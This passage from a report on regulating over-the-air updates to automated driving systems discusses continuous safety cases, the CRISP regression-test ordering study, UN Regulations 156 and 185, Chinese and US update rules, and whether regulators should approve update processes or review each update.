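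Fine-tuning causes similar problems outside driving. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that it can change a system's risks after the developer has argued that the system is safe, and that some suppliers change their models without notice. A car that stores its own weights avoids unannounced changes. But if its developer builds on another company's language model, and that company replaces the model before the next update, the update may change far more than the developer intended.

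### Safety cases that continue after release

Recent work on continuous safety cases aims to keep the safety argument up to date between releases as well as during them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes a life cycle in which developers start from a general framework, adapt it to a particular vehicle, and then monitor its claims on the road using safety performance indicators. These indicators are measured rates with limits attached.

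One example is an automated truck that isn't designed for heavy snow and must stop safely if it meets any. Its safety case claims that the truck detects snowfall correctly, and the indicator for this claim is the share of snowfalls it misses. If that share exceeds a set limit, engineers look for the cause. They may decide that the limit rested on a poor assumption, or they may have to change the sensors or the permitted driving conditions and revise the safety argument to match. If the general framework lacked a necessary claim, they correct the framework for future vehicles too.

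For roadworks, the indicator could be the share of construction zones that the car fails to recognise. If the safety case allows 1 miss in 1,000 and the fleet has 4 in 1,000, raising the limit to 5 would restore compliance without making the cars safer. The developer should therefore have to justify any such change in writing. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone also doesn't log the miss, so the developer would need another source to measure the rate, such as takeover records or a road authority's list of planned works.

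Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a more automated process. After an update, engineers collect the changes, monitoring logs, incident reports and reopened claims. Each claim includes an estimate of the cost of renewing its evidence, which helps engineers choose between a mathematical proof, a simulation and a manual review.

However, they have built only the design stage, which they demonstrated on a nuclear inspection robot that patrols four fixed points. Their tool rewrites part of the safety argument when the results of a mathematical check change. The check covers every state that a simplified model of the robot can reach, but it isn't feasible to cover every camera image a driving network might receive. Loba and colleagues also illustrate their process with a small example. Neither paper shows that a continuous safety case would catch a regression in an updated driving network.

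### Choosing tests for an over-the-air update

Renewing evidence takes time, particularly when a manufacturer sells many vehicle models. In the October 2026 preprint *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues tested CRISP, a method that uses results from before an update to decide which tests to run after it.

CRISP records how close each old test came to failing. If the car must stay at least 20 m behind the vehicle ahead and its smallest gap was 25 m, the margin is 5 m. After an update, CRISP runs the tests with the smallest margins first. If several vehicle models had similar margins in a scenario, it can also skip tests by running only the model with the smallest margin and assuming that the others would give the same result.

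The researchers simulated seven vehicle models in 22 driving scenarios, 12 of them copied from real roads. They kept 224 combinations as tests, 133 for adaptive cruise control and 91 for lane keeping. The original software passed all of them, so every failure after a change was a regression. They made five changes, one at a time. AP-DISC is a rival method that starts with tests in which the output signals jump abruptly. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the number of regressions CRISP missed when it skipped as many tests as it could.

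| Change | Regressions | Tests needed to find one: CRISP | AP-DISC | Random order | Missed by skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking limited to 10% | 46 of 133 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Shorter following distance, weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 9 | 3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Steering limited to 10% | 33 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Controller plans 7 steps ahead, not 30 | 25 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 17 |
| Road-curvature signal cut to 10% | 7 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 13.2 | 0 |

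AP-DISC found its first failure after 1.6 tests on average, compared with 3.0 for CRISP. CRISP was somewhat better at finding all the failures early, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.69 for AP-DISC and 0.49 for random order. AP-DISC is therefore the better choice for a developer who stops to fix the first failure, while CRISP may be a better choice for one who needs a full list of regressions.

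Skipping saved up to about 4 of 15 hours for cruise control and 3 of 9.5 hours for lane keeping. These figures don't add up to the 59 hours the paper gives for the whole suite. The 95.6% accuracy highlighted in the abstract comes from the second row, but with the same maximum skipping, CRISP missed 68% of the regressions caused by the shorter planning horizon. After that change, vehicles that had behaved alike no longer did.

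Both functions in the study run on a conventional controller, which calculates its commands from an explicit model of the vehicle, rather than on a learned driving network. The changes also made 8% to 36% of tests fail, far more than a developer would expect from a real update. Random order works well when failures are that common. If an update caused 3 regressions in 1,000 tests, random order would need about 250 tests on average to find the first, so a good ordering would save far more time.

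It is unclear whether margins from earlier runs would be a good guide to test order for a retrained network. Bombarda and colleagues found that margins work best when an update leaves the software's general behaviour intact. Fine-tuning can disturb driving much more widely, as it did in ContinualDrive, so passing a test comfortably before the update may be little assurance of passing it afterwards. It seems reasonable to use margins to decide which tests to run first, but risky to use them to decide which to skip.

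### UN Regulation No. 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) is the main international rule on vehicle software updates. UNECE is the United Nations body that develops vehicle regulations, which many countries outside Europe also apply. The regulation has been in force since January 2021. According to the software company itemis, it covers both cable and wireless updates.

The regulation works through type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer must first show that it has a sound system for managing updates, including a way to identify software. The regulation provides for an identification number called an RXSWIN. Each number refers to the software relevant to one UN regulation, such as the one on steering. According to UL, a testing company, an inspector can read the number from the vehicle and determine its approval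 status. The manufacturer must know exactly which software versions each number covers.

For every update, the manufacturer must also assess whether it affects an existing approval, which may then need an extension. The records must cover the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the configuration before and after, and the vehicles that will receive it. They must also confirm that the update passed the manufacturer's verification and validation. Haldex's *What is R156?* adds that authorities can use this evidence for approvals, recalls and periodic inspections.

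For the construction-zone update, these records would let an auditor identify the new software and see why the developer installed it. But the regulation doesn't limit regressions, so the manufacturer could confirm that the update passed without listing the ten scenarios that regressed. The provision on returning to an earlier version applies only when an installation fails or is interrupted, and it allows a safe state as an alternative. It doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

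Regulators are still revising the identification rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) lists an August 2025 proposal for a new series of amendments. Under the interpretation given there, manufacturers that update registered vehicles would need an identification number for every type approval they assess during the update, except for systems whose software they do not plan to update.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

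UNECE's vehicle forum voted for UN rules on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The vote covered two documents with the same technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own laws. The other is draft Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals and is not yet in force.

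The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The new rules depend less on fixed driving tests than many vehicle regulations do. Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach. This approach suits a network that can fail in more ways than a short list of tests could cover, but it makes the outcome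 depend heavily on how well an authority can judge the manufacturer's argument.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) records that in November 2025 the United Kingdom proposed deleting a paragraph on validating software updates from the draft regulation. The paragraph should have been deleted earlier, when the drafting group approved separate proposals on cyber security and updates. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the final rules as consistent with No. 156. The new regulation therefore probably leaves much of the handling of updates to No. 156. The duty to monitor and report in service would still matter after an update, because it could reveal that a car no longer drives as its safety case claims.

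### Rules in China and the United States

China places more weight on approval before release. Its industry ministry issued guidance in 2021 that bars manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions through software without approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened oversight of over-the-air updates, which manufacturers must file with the government. A national standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' session reports, China is also preparing a national regulation on automated driving that builds on the UN draft but is more detailed.

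In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve updates in advance. Once a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, federal recall rules require it to report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. A remedy delivered wirelessly still counts as a recall. But if the manufacturer regards a change as an ordinary improvement, the recall rules don't require a report. The rules are designed to correct known defects, and they don't require the manufacturer to show that a remedy leaves the rest of the driving unchanged.

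NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so the new guidance is unlikely to affect software updates soon.

### Standards, and the evidence each rule calls for

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. *A Scalable Framework* summarises it as a life cycle that includes checking training and test data and monitoring the AI while it runs. Loba and colleagues note that the standard treats the safety argument as work that continues throughout the system's life and includes a warning that some operating conditions can invalidate the argument. ISO 24089 covers software update engineering. Its published scope covers how a company organises this work and carries out individual update projects, including how it assembles and delivers update packages.

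The table separates the kinds of evidence involved.

| Rule or standard | Process | Driving behaviour | Network internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN No. 156 | Update management, identification, impact assessment, records | Confirmation that the update passed the manufacturer's tests | None |
| Draft UN No. 185 | Safety management system | Safety case, tests, reports from service | No particular method |
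| China's update rules | Filing, approval and records | Tests behind the approval of a driving function | No particular method |
| US recall rules | Defect report and remedy plan | The incidents or tests that revealed the defect | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data checks and management over the life cycle | Testing and monitoring | No particular method |
| ISO 24089 | Update engineering | Outside its main scope | None |

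Identification numbers and hashes show which network is in the car, not how it works, so they don't count as evidence about its internals. A developer could still voluntarily add internal evidence to a safety case. For the construction-zone update, an engineer could use activation patching to test whether the network's new response to cones causes the car to leave a closing lane. This would help explain the repair, but an authority would still need driving tests to find the regressions.

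### Approving the process or reviewing each update

The strongest reason to approve an update process in advance is speed. While an authority reviews a correction for construction zones, cars either keep driving with a known fault or lose access to freeways. The authority would also struggle to repeat the tests, since it would need the developer's recordings, simulator and substantial computing power. An audit of the process can find weaknesses that affect every update, such as testing at the same roadworks that supplied the training data.

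A retrained network can get much worse even when its developer follows the same training procedure as before. In ContinualDrive, one planner's performance collapsed at its seventh update, which used the same procedure as the first six. An auditor who had approved that procedure would have had no warning. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer first judges whether an update affects its approval, and has a commercial reason to decide that the update doesn't.

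An authority that reviews only significant updates has to define "significant". It would make more sense to set limits on behaviour before training than to use the number of changed weights or the change in the average score, since both can be small when an update causes many regressions. For the construction-zone update, the authority could require a review if the new checkpoint causes any new collision, or more than five regressions where there are no roadworks. The ten lost scenarios would then trigger a review even though the average barely changed.

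Advance approval suits identification, security and installation, which work much the same way from one update to the next. It is much weaker evidence of how a retrained network drives. A regulator could approve those routine processes in advance, require scene-by-scene results whenever the weights change, and review updates that exceed the agreed limits.

The developer would still choose most of the test scenarios, so the authority might also test updates on secret scenarios of its own. If an update showed no regressions in 300 independent secret scenarios, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the regression rate in similar driving. The authority would have to replace these scenarios regularly, because the developer would learn a little about them from each verdict.
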